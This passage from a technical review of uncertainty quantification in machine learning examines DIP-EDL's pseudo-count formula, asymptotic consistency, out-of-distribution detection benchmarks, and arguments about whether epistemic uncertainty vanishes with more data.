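Write $\hat p$ for the estimates and $m_k$ for the average probability that the Dirichlet distribution gives to class $k$. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $n$ gives

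$$m_k \;=\; \frac{\alpha_k/n + \hat p(x)\,\hat p(k \mid x)}{\alpha_0/n + \hat p(x)} \;\longrightarrow\; p(k \mid x).$$

The prior terms vanish as $n$ grows, and the density then cancels. The variance is

$$\frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{\alpha_0 + n\,\hat p(x) + 1},$$

which goes to zero because the denominator grows without limit. A distribution whose mean approaches the truth and whose variance approaches zero must concentrate on the truth.

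The proof does not require an accurate density estimate. If the estimator always returned half the true density, the pseudo-count would still grow without limit and the density would still cancel. The proof would also hold if the estimator returned 1 for every input, although the method would then have no distributional awareness. The theorem therefore establishes only asymptotic consistency. Distributional awareness comes from the formula, and only to the extent that the estimator gives unfamiliar inputs lower densities than familiar ones.

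Consistent density estimation is a demanding assumption for images. If we know only that a density's slope is bounded, the best achievable error falls as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions. In the 640-dimensional feature space the method uses for CIFAR-10, halving the error would take about $10^{193}$ times as much data. A normal distribution is much easier to fit, but the fit converges to the true density only if the features are normally distributed.

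Asymptotic consistency depends mostly on the assumption about the classifier. If the classifier converges to the wrong probabilities, the pseudo-count still grows and the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on those probabilities.

### Earlier versions of the formula

A Posterior Network multiplies the number of training examples in each class, $N_k$, by the density of the input within that class. With exact quantities this gives the same pseudo-counts as DIP-EDL, because Bayes' rule says that

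$$n\,p(x)\,p(k \mid x) \;=\; n\,p(k)\,p(x \mid k).$$

Suppose each class in the first row of the table has 500 examples. The class densities at the input are then 0.07 and 0.03, and the pseudo-counts are 35 and 15 either way.

Errors in density estimates affect the two methods differently. If a Posterior Network halves its density estimate for the first class, that class's pseudo-count drops to 17.5 and its predicted probability falls from 0.69 to 0.54. If DIP-EDL halves its single density estimate, both classes' pseudo-counts halve and the predicted probability falls only from 0.69 to 0.685. DIP-EDL also needs only one density model, which saves computation when there are many classes.

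Separate training matters even more for asymptotic consistency. Joint training on the evidential loss can cancel the effect of a larger sample in a Posterior Network. DIP-EDL applies no loss to the total pseudo-count, so the count keeps its factor of $n$.

Most of the formula is older than DIP-EDL. In *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) had already replaced the separate class densities with one density and an ordinary classifier output. They multiply the density by a "certainty budget", a constant scaled with the number of latent dimensions. They prove that, under mild conditions on the encoder and the density, the pseudo-count goes to zero as almost any input is scaled toward infinity. This guarantees distributional awareness far from the data, and Carlotti and colleagues offer no such guarantee. But the budget doesn't include the sample size, so nothing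 in the formula makes uncertainty vanish as data accumulate. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does include the sample size. It writes the pseudo-count of a posterior network as sample size times density times class probability, the same product as in DIP-EDL, but for latent representations instead of raw inputs.

DIP-EDL adds the separate training and the theorem. It is also described as working in the input space, unlike Posterior Networks, and it does so for MNIST, where a normalizing flow models all 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, however, it estimates density from the classifier's learned features. It does the same for spectra from the LAMOST telescope, where the classifier learns to tell galaxies from quasars and stars are the unfamiliar class. Feature collapse is therefore a risk for DIP-EDL too.

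### Results on images

The method works almost perfectly on MNIST. Carlotti and colleagues report 99.5 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9997 for detecting the Japanese characters of K-MNIST, compared with 0.912 for standard EDL and 0.960 for a Posterior Network. The method's Brier score on those characters was 0.001, so its predictions were very close to uniform, while the Posterior Network's score was 0.492.

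The closest competitor was DAEDL, with an AUROC of 0.9987. Yoon and Kim (2024) proposed it in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* because standard EDL doesn't account for how far a test input is from the training data.

CIFAR-10 was harder. The table gives the results from an earlier version of the DIP-EDL paper, averaged over four runs. R-EDL is a variant of EDL that tunes the regularization constant on validation data.

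| Method | Accuracy | Brier, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | Brier, CIFAR-100 | Brier, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 81.4% | 0.331 | 0.818 | 0.877 | 0.065 | 0.024 |
| R-EDL | 89.6% | 0.172 | 0.736 | 0.758 | 0.117 | 0.074 |
| DAEDL | 88.9% | 0.174 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| Posterior Network | 82.0% | 0.257 | 0.781 | 0.823 | 0.453 | 0.422 |
| DIP-EDL | 91.8% | 0.133 | 0.813 | 0.915 | 0.633 | 0.549 |

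DIP-EDL was the most accurate method and the best at detecting house numbers, but it was slightly worse than standard EDL at detecting CIFAR-100 images. Its Brier scores on unfamiliar images were the worst of the five methods. A prediction that puts all its probability on one of ten classes scores 0.9 against the uniform target, so a score of 0.633 means the method was very confident about many images from classes absent from its training data.

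The revised version of the paper uses a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. In its ablation study, the full method had 95.0 per cent accuracy and AUROCs of 0.900 on CIFAR-100 and 0.969 on house numbers. The Brier scores on unfamiliar images fell to 0.330 and 0.103. The pseudo-count formula hadn't changed, so the gains probably came from better features.

The earlier version left out deep ensembles because they need several runs per input, but the revised version added ensembles of five networks as a baseline. The results above suggest that ensembles are strong competitors. Hofman and colleagues' ensemble of ten smaller networks detected CIFAR-100 images about as well as DIP-EDL did with a larger network, and Kirsch's ensembles were at least as good as DIP-EDL at detecting house numbers.

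### What each component contributes

The ablation study removes the sample size, the density estimator or the classifier from the formula. These are the results for the larger network.

| Components kept | Accuracy | Brier, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Brier, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density only | 10.0% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.0000 |
| Classifier only | 95.0% | 0.754 | 0.502 | 0.006 |
| Density and classifier | 95.0% | 0.765 | 0.900 | 0.0004 |
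| Sample size and classifier | 95.0% | 0.083 | 0.504 | 0.695 |
| All three | 95.0% | 0.098 | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The AUROC is necessarily the same in every row that includes the density estimator. The classifier's probabilities add up to one, so vacuity depends only on the density and the sample size, and multiplying every density by the same sample size doesn't change their order. Without the density estimator, vacuity is therefore constant and can't do better than chance. The classifier's own confidence often identifies many unfamiliar images, so the low AUROC in those rows doesn't show that the classifier has no useful information about them.

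DIP-EDL is therefore exactly as good a detector as its density estimator. For CIFAR-10, both that estimator and DDU fit a normal distribution to each class of features from a spectrally normalized network. Given the same network, the two methods should rank images in essentially the same order. DDU's poor result on the near-OOD ImageNet images suggests that DIP-EDL might also do poorly on them.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain why such results reveal little about epistemic uncertainty in the sense of not knowing the class probabilities. The best possible OOD score is the density ratio that Li and colleagues described, which doesn't involve the labels. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods, including DDU and Posterior Networks, on CIFAR-10 test images with about fifty human labels each. A method's success at detecting OOD images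 was almost unrelated to its ability to identify the images where its predictions were furthest from the best possible, with rank correlations of 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images.

Including the sample size improves the Brier score on familiar images from 0.765 to 0.098, but worsens it on CIFAR-100 images from 0.0004 to 0.330. Without the sample size, the method gives almost uniform predictions for everything, which is why its CIFAR-100 score is nearly perfect. On familiar images, including the sample size mostly undoes the effect of the flat prior, and the classifier with a large constant pseudo-count does better than the full method, scoring 0.083.

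The density estimator slightly worsens results on familiar images, probably because it pulls predictions for unusual ones towards uniform even when the classifier is right. But it cuts the Brier score on CIFAR-100 images by about half, from 0.695 to 0.330.

### The density in the experiments is not a density

Log densities of images are often below −1,000, and a computer rounds the exponential of such a number to zero. Carlotti and colleagues avoid this by standardizing the log densities. They subtract the average over the training set, $\mu$, and divide by the standard deviation, $s$. The pseudo-count then becomes

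$$n\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \hat p(x)-\mu}{s}\right) \;=\; n\left(\frac{\hat p(x)}{e^{\mu}}\right)^{1/s}.$$

An image with average log density now has a pseudo-count of $n$, or 40,000 for CIFAR-10, as if the model had seen $n$ labels for that one image. The ablation results fit this interpretation. Without the factor $n$, such an image has a pseudo-count of 1, and a perfect classifier with that pseudo-count would have a Brier score of 0.744, close to the 0.765 in the table.

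One advantage of standardizing is that inputs in metres and centimetres give the same pseudo-counts. Changing the units adds the same constant to every log density, and subtracting the average removes it. Nonlinear changes of scale still affect the pseudo-counts.

The disadvantage is that the pseudo-count no longer estimates the number of nearby examples. The average training image gets a pseudo-count of $n$ whether the images are tightly packed or thinly spread. Dividing by $s$ also greatly weakens the effect of low density. If 640 features followed a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the log density would be about 18. An image with a log density 100 below average would be $e^{100}$ times less probable than a typical one, so its pseudo-count should be almost zero. With standardizing, the pseudo-count is about 150 instead. Vacuity is then only 0.06, and the final prediction still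 gives a class a probability of 94 per cent if the classifier is certain of it.

Carlotti and colleagues attribute the high Brier scores on unfamiliar images to the difficulty of estimating densities for complex images. The calculation suggests that standardizing also contributes. With ten classes and 40,000 examples, vacuity reaches 0.5 only when an image's log density is 8.3 standard deviations below average. Evidently the unfamiliar characters in the MNIST test fall that far below average, while many CIFAR-100 images don't.

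### Sensitivity tests

The revised paper tests how much the scale of the density matters by multiplying every pseudo-count by a constant $\gamma$. In the table below, the last column is calculated from the formula for an image with average log density, and the other columns are measurements.

| $\gamma$ | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Brier, CIFAR-10 | Brier, CIFAR-100 | Brier, house numbers | Vacuity of an average image |
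|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.115 | 0.213 | 0.060 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.100 | 0.321 | 0.122 | 0.00025 |
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.092 | 0.419 | 0.199 | 0.000025 |

Carlotti and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the scale of the density. The constant AUROC can't support this, because multiplying all the pseudo-counts by the same number never changes their order. The amount of reported uncertainty is not robust, since it changes by a factor of a hundred and the Brier score on CIFAR-100 images almost doubles.

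The constant $\gamma$ stands in for the neighbourhood volume that the derivation leaves out, and the data do not determine it. DIP-EDL therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice, as EDL does, but the consequences are milder. EDL's constant permanently fixes the level of uncertainty, while $\gamma$ determines how many examples DIP-EDL needs to reach a given level.

A second test added random noise to the standardized log densities. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.901 to 0.873, and a standard deviation of 5 lowered it to 0.800. On MNIST, even the larger amount of noise hardly changed the AUROC. Replacing the densities with random numbers reduced detection to chance, as expected, but improved the Brier score on familiar CIFAR-10 images from 0.100 to 0.085.

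This is a mild test because the noise is independent for each image and preserves the average difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Real density models make systematic errors, which can reverse the ranking. For example, image models can assign high likelihoods to images of house numbers.

### Is the reported uncertainty the right size?

The paper's results tables for DIP-EDL all use a single training-set size per dataset. They show the effect of removing $n$ from the formula, but not whether the reported uncertainty tracks the classifier's actual errors as the training set grows.

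DIP-EDL's epistemic uncertainty seems to shrink too fast. The pseudo-count is proportional to the sample size, so ten times as many examples give one tenth of the uncertainty. This would be correct if nearby examples had the same class probabilities as the input. With continuous inputs they usually don't, and in the earlier calculation with ten features, the number of useful labels grew only as $n^{1/6}$. At that rate, a million times as much data would give only ten times as many useful labels, but DIP-EDL would multiply its pseudo-count by a million. A neural network may learn faster than local averaging, but in the scaling experiments, network errors often fell much more slowly than $1/n$.

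The size of the discrepancy can be estimated because, as Paplhám and colleagues note, a Bayesian model's mutual information equals its expected excess log loss from not knowing the true probabilities. In Khorasani and colleagues' experiment with three classes of synthetic animals, ResNet-18's actual excess loss after 40,000 training images was 0.026 nats. A Dirichlet distribution with three classes and a pseudo-count of 40,000 has a mutual information of about 0.000025 nats, roughly a thousandth of that loss. DIP-EDL wasn't part of the experiment, but its formula would assign about this much uncertainty to an average image, regardless of how accurate the classifier was.

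A method can therefore satisfy the theorem and still be badly overconfident at every practical sample size. If the Dirichlet distribution narrows faster than the classifier improves, the true probabilities may lie many standard deviations from the prediction, even though both the width and the error go to zero. Asymptotic consistency as Carlotti and colleagues define it doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't constrain the rate of convergence.

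### Other methods from 2026

Two other approaches from 2026 aim for similar behaviour without estimating a density. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* uses an ensemble whose members can each predict several separate clusters of outcomes. Its convergence theorem covers asymptotic consistency, but no theorem guarantees that the members will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. In experiments on choosing which examples to label, the method matched or beat all four alternatives on three benchmarks, but these experiments don't directly test either requirement.

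Fortini and colleagues come closer to testing both requirements. They list three properties an uncertainty estimate should have: epistemic uncertainty falls as examples accumulate, it is largest far from the data, and aleatoric uncertainty dominates near class boundaries or where noise is high. Their estimates for TabPFN had all three on the logistic-regression task. On one of the toy datasets where epistemic uncertainty was low far from the data, it still fell with more examples, so the estimates failed only the distributional awareness requirement.

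They suggest that this failure could be useful in Bayesian optimization. A search for new drugs, for example, may need to stay close to known molecules that are stable and non-toxic, but a method that favours high uncertainty can recommend extreme candidates. Low uncertainty far from the data would keep the search near familiar molecules. But that low uncertainty would be misleading, and an explicit penalty for distance from the data would have the same effect without distorting the uncertainty estimate.

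## Can more training data remove uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs?

DIP-EDL counts only labels near an input, so data from one region don't reduce its uncertainty in another. Most models, by contrast, apply the same parameters to every input, so training data can make them more certain even in regions with no data. Li and colleagues argue that, with enough data, epistemic uncertainty disappears for all inputs, including out-of-distribution ones. If that were always true, any asymptotically consistent method would eventually lose distributional awareness.

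### Uncertainty about the label and about the source

The argument relies on distinguishing label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is correct, from out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Benchmarks often use epistemic uncertainty about labels to detect OOD inputs, based on the intuition that an input from an unseen distribution is what Hofman and colleagues call "the prototypical case of ignorance".

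A classifier can be unsure of a familiar image's label and confident about an unfamiliar image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label applies. When Li and colleagues used scores based on the classifier's outputs to distinguish these photographs from images outside ImageNet's classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three collections of unfamiliar images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

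Confidence about an unfamiliar input isn't always a mistake. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted about 95 per cent of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions and not used in training. Li and colleagues count these as detection failures, but many of the confident predictions may have been correct because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data.

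More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty about an input without changing its OOD score. In the earlier example, a thousand of the million patients in the training data are 95 years old. Suppose a clinic whose patients are spread evenly between the ages of 91 and 100 starts using the classifier. One in ten of its patients is 95, compared with one in a thousand in the training data, so that age is a hundred times as common at the clinic. This ratio is the best possible OOD score in the analysis by Paplhám and colleagues, and it stays at 100 however large the training set is. But if patients of the same age have the same label probabilities in both places, a thousand labels are plenty to learn from, so epistemic uncertainty should be low even though the patients clearly come from a different source.

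### The argument from unlimited data

Li and colleagues then note that as the training set grows without limit, the posterior over the model's parameters collapses to a point, so epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for every input. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't measure unfamiliarity.

They illustrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear layer on them to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior over the layer's weights contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with a single best set of weights. More data removed the advantage of the Bayesian treatment, but the model kept some ability to detect OOD inputs. The earlier calculation for this method predicts the same trend, since it showed that more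 data weakens the method's limit on confidence.

The experiment's score, the highest class probability, reflects noise as well as epistemic uncertainty. A purely epistemic score could in principle still rank inputs in the same order while all its values shrink, as it does in Bayesian linear regression.

In classification, however, more data can give an unfamiliar input lower epistemic uncertainty than a familiar one. In the earlier Laplace example, mutual information far from the data was about 0.44 nats. With 25 times as much data, it falls to about 0.000005 nats, because almost no plausible slope predicts the opposite class. At a familiar input near the decision boundary, it falls only in inverse proportion to the sample size, for example from 0.01 to 0.0004 nats. Li and colleagues' conclusion can therefore hold for purely epistemic scores too.

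It is less clear how much this matters at the dataset sizes people use. Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian OOD scores did better than their deterministic counterparts with 5,000 or fewer training examples from MNIST or CIFAR-10. That fits the argument but doesn't show that the advantage disappears with more data. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, Hofman and colleagues' ensemble still detected unfamiliar images better than a plain network. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and found that mutual information separated unfamiliar images most reliably, but notes that such rankings can depend on the type of shift.

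### A bit that the training data never reveal

The argument from unlimited data assumes that the data eventually determine every parameter. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a simple problem where they don't. Every input is either 0 or 1, and all the training inputs are 0. A hidden bit $J$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label at input 1 always equals $J$, but labels at input 0 are fair coin flips whatever the value of $J$, so no amount of training data helps predict the label at 1.

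The proof has four steps:

1. Whether $J$ is 0 or 1, the training labels are $n$ fair coin flips. The data are equally probable in both cases, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each value at one half.
2. The label at 1 equals $J$, so the total uncertainty about it is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats.
3. Anyone who knew $J$ could predict the label with certainty. The aleatoric part is therefore zero, and the whole $\log 2$ is mutual information.
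4. A single label from input 1 reveals $J$ and reduces the uncertainty to zero.

Exact Bayesian inference with a correct model gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.693 nats here, whether it has ten training examples or ten billion. If asymptotic consistency were required for every possible input, this correct answer would count as a failure.

Young also adds noise, so the label at 1 matches $J$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the uncertainty at 1 is 0.368 nats epistemic and 0.325 nats aleatoric. Labels from input 0 still change neither part. One label from input 1 lowers the epistemic part to an average of 0.146 nats, and a second lowers it to 0.083.

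### Three kinds of uncertainty

Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data people are able to collect. Let $\mathrm{EU}(n)$ be the epistemic uncertainty after $n$ examples. Let $\mathrm{EU}_{\text{same}}$ be the lowest level that more data from the training distribution could achieve, and $\mathrm{EU}_{\text{other}}$ the lowest level with other sources as well. Then

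$$\mathrm{EU}(n) = \underbrace{\mathrm{EU}(n)-\mathrm{EU}_{\text{same}}}_{\text{sample-reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{EU}_{\text{same}}-\mathrm{EU}_{\text{other}}}_{\text{mechanism-reducible}} + \mathrm{EU}_{\text{other}} .$$

The two labelled parts and aleatoric uncertainty make up Young's three-way division. In the hidden-bit example, all the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, so the last term is zero. That term would be positive if no available source could reveal the bit, a case the three-way division leaves out.

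This distinction matters when deciding what data to buy. A hospital that wants to diagnose children with a classifier trained on adults may gain nothing from more scans of adults, however high the reported uncertainty. A single epistemic score doesn't show whether the model needs more data or different data. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) make a similar distinction in *Robustness quantification*. More training data can reduce the gap between the model and the training distribution, but reducing uncertainty about the gap between the training and test distributions requires labelled data from the test distribution.

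Young presents the example as a contradiction between how researchers measure epistemic uncertainty and how they define it. They measure it by mutual information but define it as the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. In the example, all the uncertainty counts as epistemic when measured this way, yet more data would remove none of it. Young attributes the definition to Kendall and Gal, but they made an exception for out-of-distribution inputs, such as input 1.

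Young replies to this kind of objection that common practices depend on the literal definition, even if few people would defend it. For instance, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same distribution, which would be wasted effort here. The criticism is fair for such systems, but it doesn't undermine Kendall and Gal's measurements of shrinking uncertainty, because their test images resembled their training images.

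### When a few training inputs fall in the other region

Real datasets often contain a few examples from a rare region. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the training inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. In the version without noise, the first label from input 1 removes the epistemic uncertainty. The probability that $n$ examples include no label from input 1 is $(1-\eta)^n$, so the expected epistemic uncertainty is $(1-\eta)^n \log 2$.

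| Share of training inputs at 1 | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.254 | 0.00003 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.00003 | about 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.686 | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.00003 |
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If the region is ten times as rare, the same reduction in uncertainty takes ten times as much data. The required sample size is therefore of order $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the region's share of the data, and grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches zero.

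Young proves the same result with noise. After $k$ labels from input 1, epistemic uncertainty is at most $\rho^k$ and at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\rho^{2k}$, where $\rho = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$ and $c$ is its starting value. The number of such labels among $n$ examples is random, and averaging over it gives

$$\frac{c}{2}\Big(1-\eta(1-2\varepsilon)^2\Big)^n \;\le\; \mathrm{EU}_\eta(n) \;\le\; \Big(1-\eta(1-\rho)\Big)^n .$$

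For any positive $\eta$, the upper bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so asymptotic consistency holds. But the lower bound keeps the uncertainty above a quarter of its starting value while $n\eta(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is at most one half. With 10 per cent noise ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) and one useful example in a thousand ($\eta = 0.001$), this condition holds for about the first 780 examples.

### Can familiar data increase the uncertainty?

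In another of Young's results, adding training data raises epistemic uncertainty outside the training range. The problem uses a Gaussian process with training inputs between −3 and 3. One hypothesis is that the function's scale stays the same outside that range, and the other is that it grows by 0.25 for each unit of distance. The hypotheses are identical inside the range, so the training data can't show which is true. At input 4, the mutual information between the label and the correct hypothesis rose from 0.0115 nats with two training examples to 0.0145 with 32. It rose at every step in all ten repetitions.

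The rise in epistemic uncertainty is real, but it depends on what counts as epistemic. Young's calculation includes only doubt about which hypothesis is correct, and treats doubt about the function's values as aleatoric. More examples make each hypothesis's predictions more precise, so the two sets of predictions become easier to tell apart. Total uncertainty about the label can't rise on average as data arrive. If epistemic uncertainty also included doubt about the function's values, as it usually does for a Gaussian process, it couldn't rise on average either, because it would differ from the total only by the constant measurement noise.

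Young turns the result into a test. If training data carry no information about which hypothesis is true, this mutual information can't fall as more data are added, so a clear fall shows that the data are informative. When Young compared 2 with 24 training examples, the test detected no fall in any of ten runs where the data couldn't distinguish the hypotheses, and a significant fall in all ten where they could. But the test requires known hypotheses, and it may miss a slow decline, so finding no fall doesn't prove that more data would be useless.

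### What ensembles report instead

The networks in an ensemble may agree even when the true epistemic uncertainty stays high. Young's first theorem on ensembles assumes that training brings every network close to the single best predictor. In the problem with the hidden bit, the best prediction without knowing $J$ is 50 per cent. Well-trained networks all approach this prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive.

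Young confirmed this with ensembles of eight small networks, in the version with 10 per cent noise. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The total uncertainty was about right, at 0.693 nats, but almost all of it appeared as noise. This is the problem Kirsch described for ensembles that play the game against nature perfectly. Calibration checks can't detect it, because a prediction of 50 per cent is correct on average.

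The networks in the experiment trained on a stream of separate tasks, each with its own hidden bit and with a label from input 1 as the target, so they could learn that the label is 1 in half the tasks. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one dataset, and if that dataset has no labels from input 1, nothing forces the ensemble's members to agree there. TabPFN, like the networks in the experiment, learns from many datasets, so the theorem may be relevant to it.

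A second theorem covers models that can fit the training data in many ways. Suppose the prediction is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and every training input is $(1,0)$. Training adjusts $w_1$ but never changes $w_2$, because $w_2$ has no effect on these examples. At the input $(0,1)$, each network's prediction is therefore the random value at which its $w_2$ started. For a linear model with more weights than examples and no noise, Young proves that

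$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Bayesian variance} = \tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the Bayesian prior, and $Px$ is the part of the input in directions that no training input covers. In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 networks per ensemble, the formula for the ensemble had a median error of 1.9 per cent. With $\tau = 1$, increasing $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 10 raised the ensemble's variance from about a thousandth of the correct value to a hundred times the correct value.

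Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is too strong for this theorem. The formulas for the ensemble and the Bayesian posterior both contain the factor $\lVert Px\rVert^2$, so they rank every input the same way. The ensemble's variance is zero where the data determine the prediction and positive where they don't. Only its scale is wrong, which doesn't affect AUROC but makes the size of the reported uncertainty arbitrary.

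### Limiting the requirement to the support

Li and colleagues consider a model whose data determine every parameter, and Young considers one whose data leave a relevant bit undetermined. Both situations can arise from the same measurements. Suppose someone hangs weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 kg from a spring and measures how far it stretches, with a noise variance of 1 cm². In one model, the stretch is proportional to the weight for any weight. In the other, the slope can change above 1 kg by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm per kg. The table gives the epistemic variance of the predicted stretch, in cm², with no prior knowledge of the initial slope.

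| Measurements | At 0.5 kg, either model | At 5 kg, fixed slope | At 5 kg, slope may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.000075 | 0.0075 | 4.0075 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000075 | 0.000075 | 4.000075 |

Both models are asymptotically consistent within the range of the measurements. At 5 kg, the first model's uncertainty disappears, while the second model's variance never falls below 4. The two requirements are therefore compatible if asymptotic consistency applies only within the support of the training distribution and the model includes hypotheses that agree inside the support but differ outside it.

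The first condition changes little in practice. Carlotti and colleagues state their requirement without restriction, but they state their concentration theorem only for training inputs. The second condition is harder to meet, because limiting the requirement allows uncertainty outside the support but doesn't create it. A linear layer on fixed features, like the one in Li and colleagues' experiment, will lose its uncertainty everywhere if the training features vary in every direction.

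Using shared parameters to remove uncertainty outside the support is sometimes right. If the manufacturer has shown that the spring stretches in proportion up to 10 kg, the fixed slope is the better model and its confidence at 5 kg is justified. The existing measurements can't show which model is better, because both models give them the same probability however many there are. That requires established knowledge or at least a few measurements with heavier weights.

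### Low but positive density

Limiting the requirement to the support is straightforward only if every input is clearly inside or outside it. As Le Lan and Dinh pointed out, adding a little Gaussian noise to images makes their density positive everywhere. A photograph of a cat is then technically within the support of the hospital's X-rays, and asymptotic consistency requires uncertainty about it to vanish with enough training data.

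The result for partial overlap shows that this makes little difference in practice. If only $10^{-20}$ of the training distribution consists of images similar enough to be informative about the cat, it takes about $10^{20}$ examples to find one. For any real dataset, the photograph is effectively outside the support. The practical boundary lies roughly where the expected number of useful labels, $n\eta$, is one, and it moves outward as the dataset grows. DIP-EDL's uncertainty changes in much the same way.

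Because this boundary moves, a fixed threshold on epistemic uncertainty flags fewer rare inputs as the dataset grows. That is correct for finding predictions that lack evidence, but not for detecting that inputs have started to come from a different source. The clinic for elderly patients would trigger a warning with 1,000 training patients but perhaps not with a million, although the change of source is the same. Aldomà and colleagues address this by treating uncertainty about the domain as a third kind of uncertainty, alongside epistemic and aleatoric.

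Modelling the inputs still can't show whether the labels have changed. The clinic's patients might respond differently to a disease from people of the same age in the training data. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even a classifier that has learned the training distribution perfectly can't measure such a difference without labelled data from the new source. They propose asking instead how far the distribution could change before the prediction would change. In one version, a share $\epsilon$ of the learned distribution is replaced by an arbitrary one. The prediction is certain to survive if

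$$\epsilon < \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the joint probabilities of the input with its most likely class and with the runner-up.

Suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at some input. If that input makes up 1 per cent of the distribution, $\Delta$ is 0.008 and the prediction can withstand a change of about 0.8 per cent. If the input is a thousand times rarer, the change the prediction can withstand is a thousand times smaller. This limit stays low for rare inputs even with unlimited training data, whereas epistemic uncertainty about them would vanish. The limit measures how vulnerable a prediction is to a shift, but it can't be used to detect one.

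## Can epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty be separated and tested?

Asymptotic consistency requires epistemic uncertainty to vanish and allows aleatoric uncertainty to remain, so testing it means measuring the two separately. But the boundary between them depends on which features the model uses.

Suppose that 90 per cent of houses with a given price and floor area sell within a month in half of a city's neighbourhoods, and 10 per cent do in the other half. The model that uses only price and floor area learns from thousands of records that the probability of a sale within a month is 50 per cent, and all 0.693 nats of uncertainty are aleatoric. The developer then adds the neighbourhood as a feature and gives the model the two rates. For a house in a neighbourhood with no sales records, the total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats, but only 0.325 is aleatoric. The other 0.368 is epistemic, because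 nobody knows yet which kind of neighbourhood it is. One sales record from that neighbourhood lowers the epistemic part to 0.146 nats on average.

Both models can be asymptotically consistent, yet with unlimited data the estimated aleatoric uncertainty is 0.693 nats for one and 0.325 for the other. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a fixed set of features. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) studies collecting additional kinds of data as well as more examples. People who use a model may also have information that its features leave out, so a doctor can be sure about a patient whose outcome is completely random given those features.

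The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the size of the model. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained networks of different widths on a two-class problem with a curved class boundary and known probabilities. With 20,000 examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. More data would not have removed this excess, so by the usual definition it was aleatoric, but wider networks removed it. Alamri and colleagues conclude that calling uncertainty "reducible" means little without naming the resource that would reduce it, such as data, computing time or a larger model.

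### How bias becomes noise

The narrow networks are an example of a general problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that a model with a systematic error counts that error as noise. They split the expected loss at an input into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \;=\; \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(p,\bar p)}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

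In this formula, $p$ is the true distribution of the outcome, $\hat p$ is the prediction from one dataset and one training run, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction over many datasets and runs. $D$ is the extra loss from predicting one distribution when another is correct. Bias and variance are both epistemic because they come from not knowing $p$. Ensembles and most other methods measure only variance, because measuring bias requires knowing $p$.

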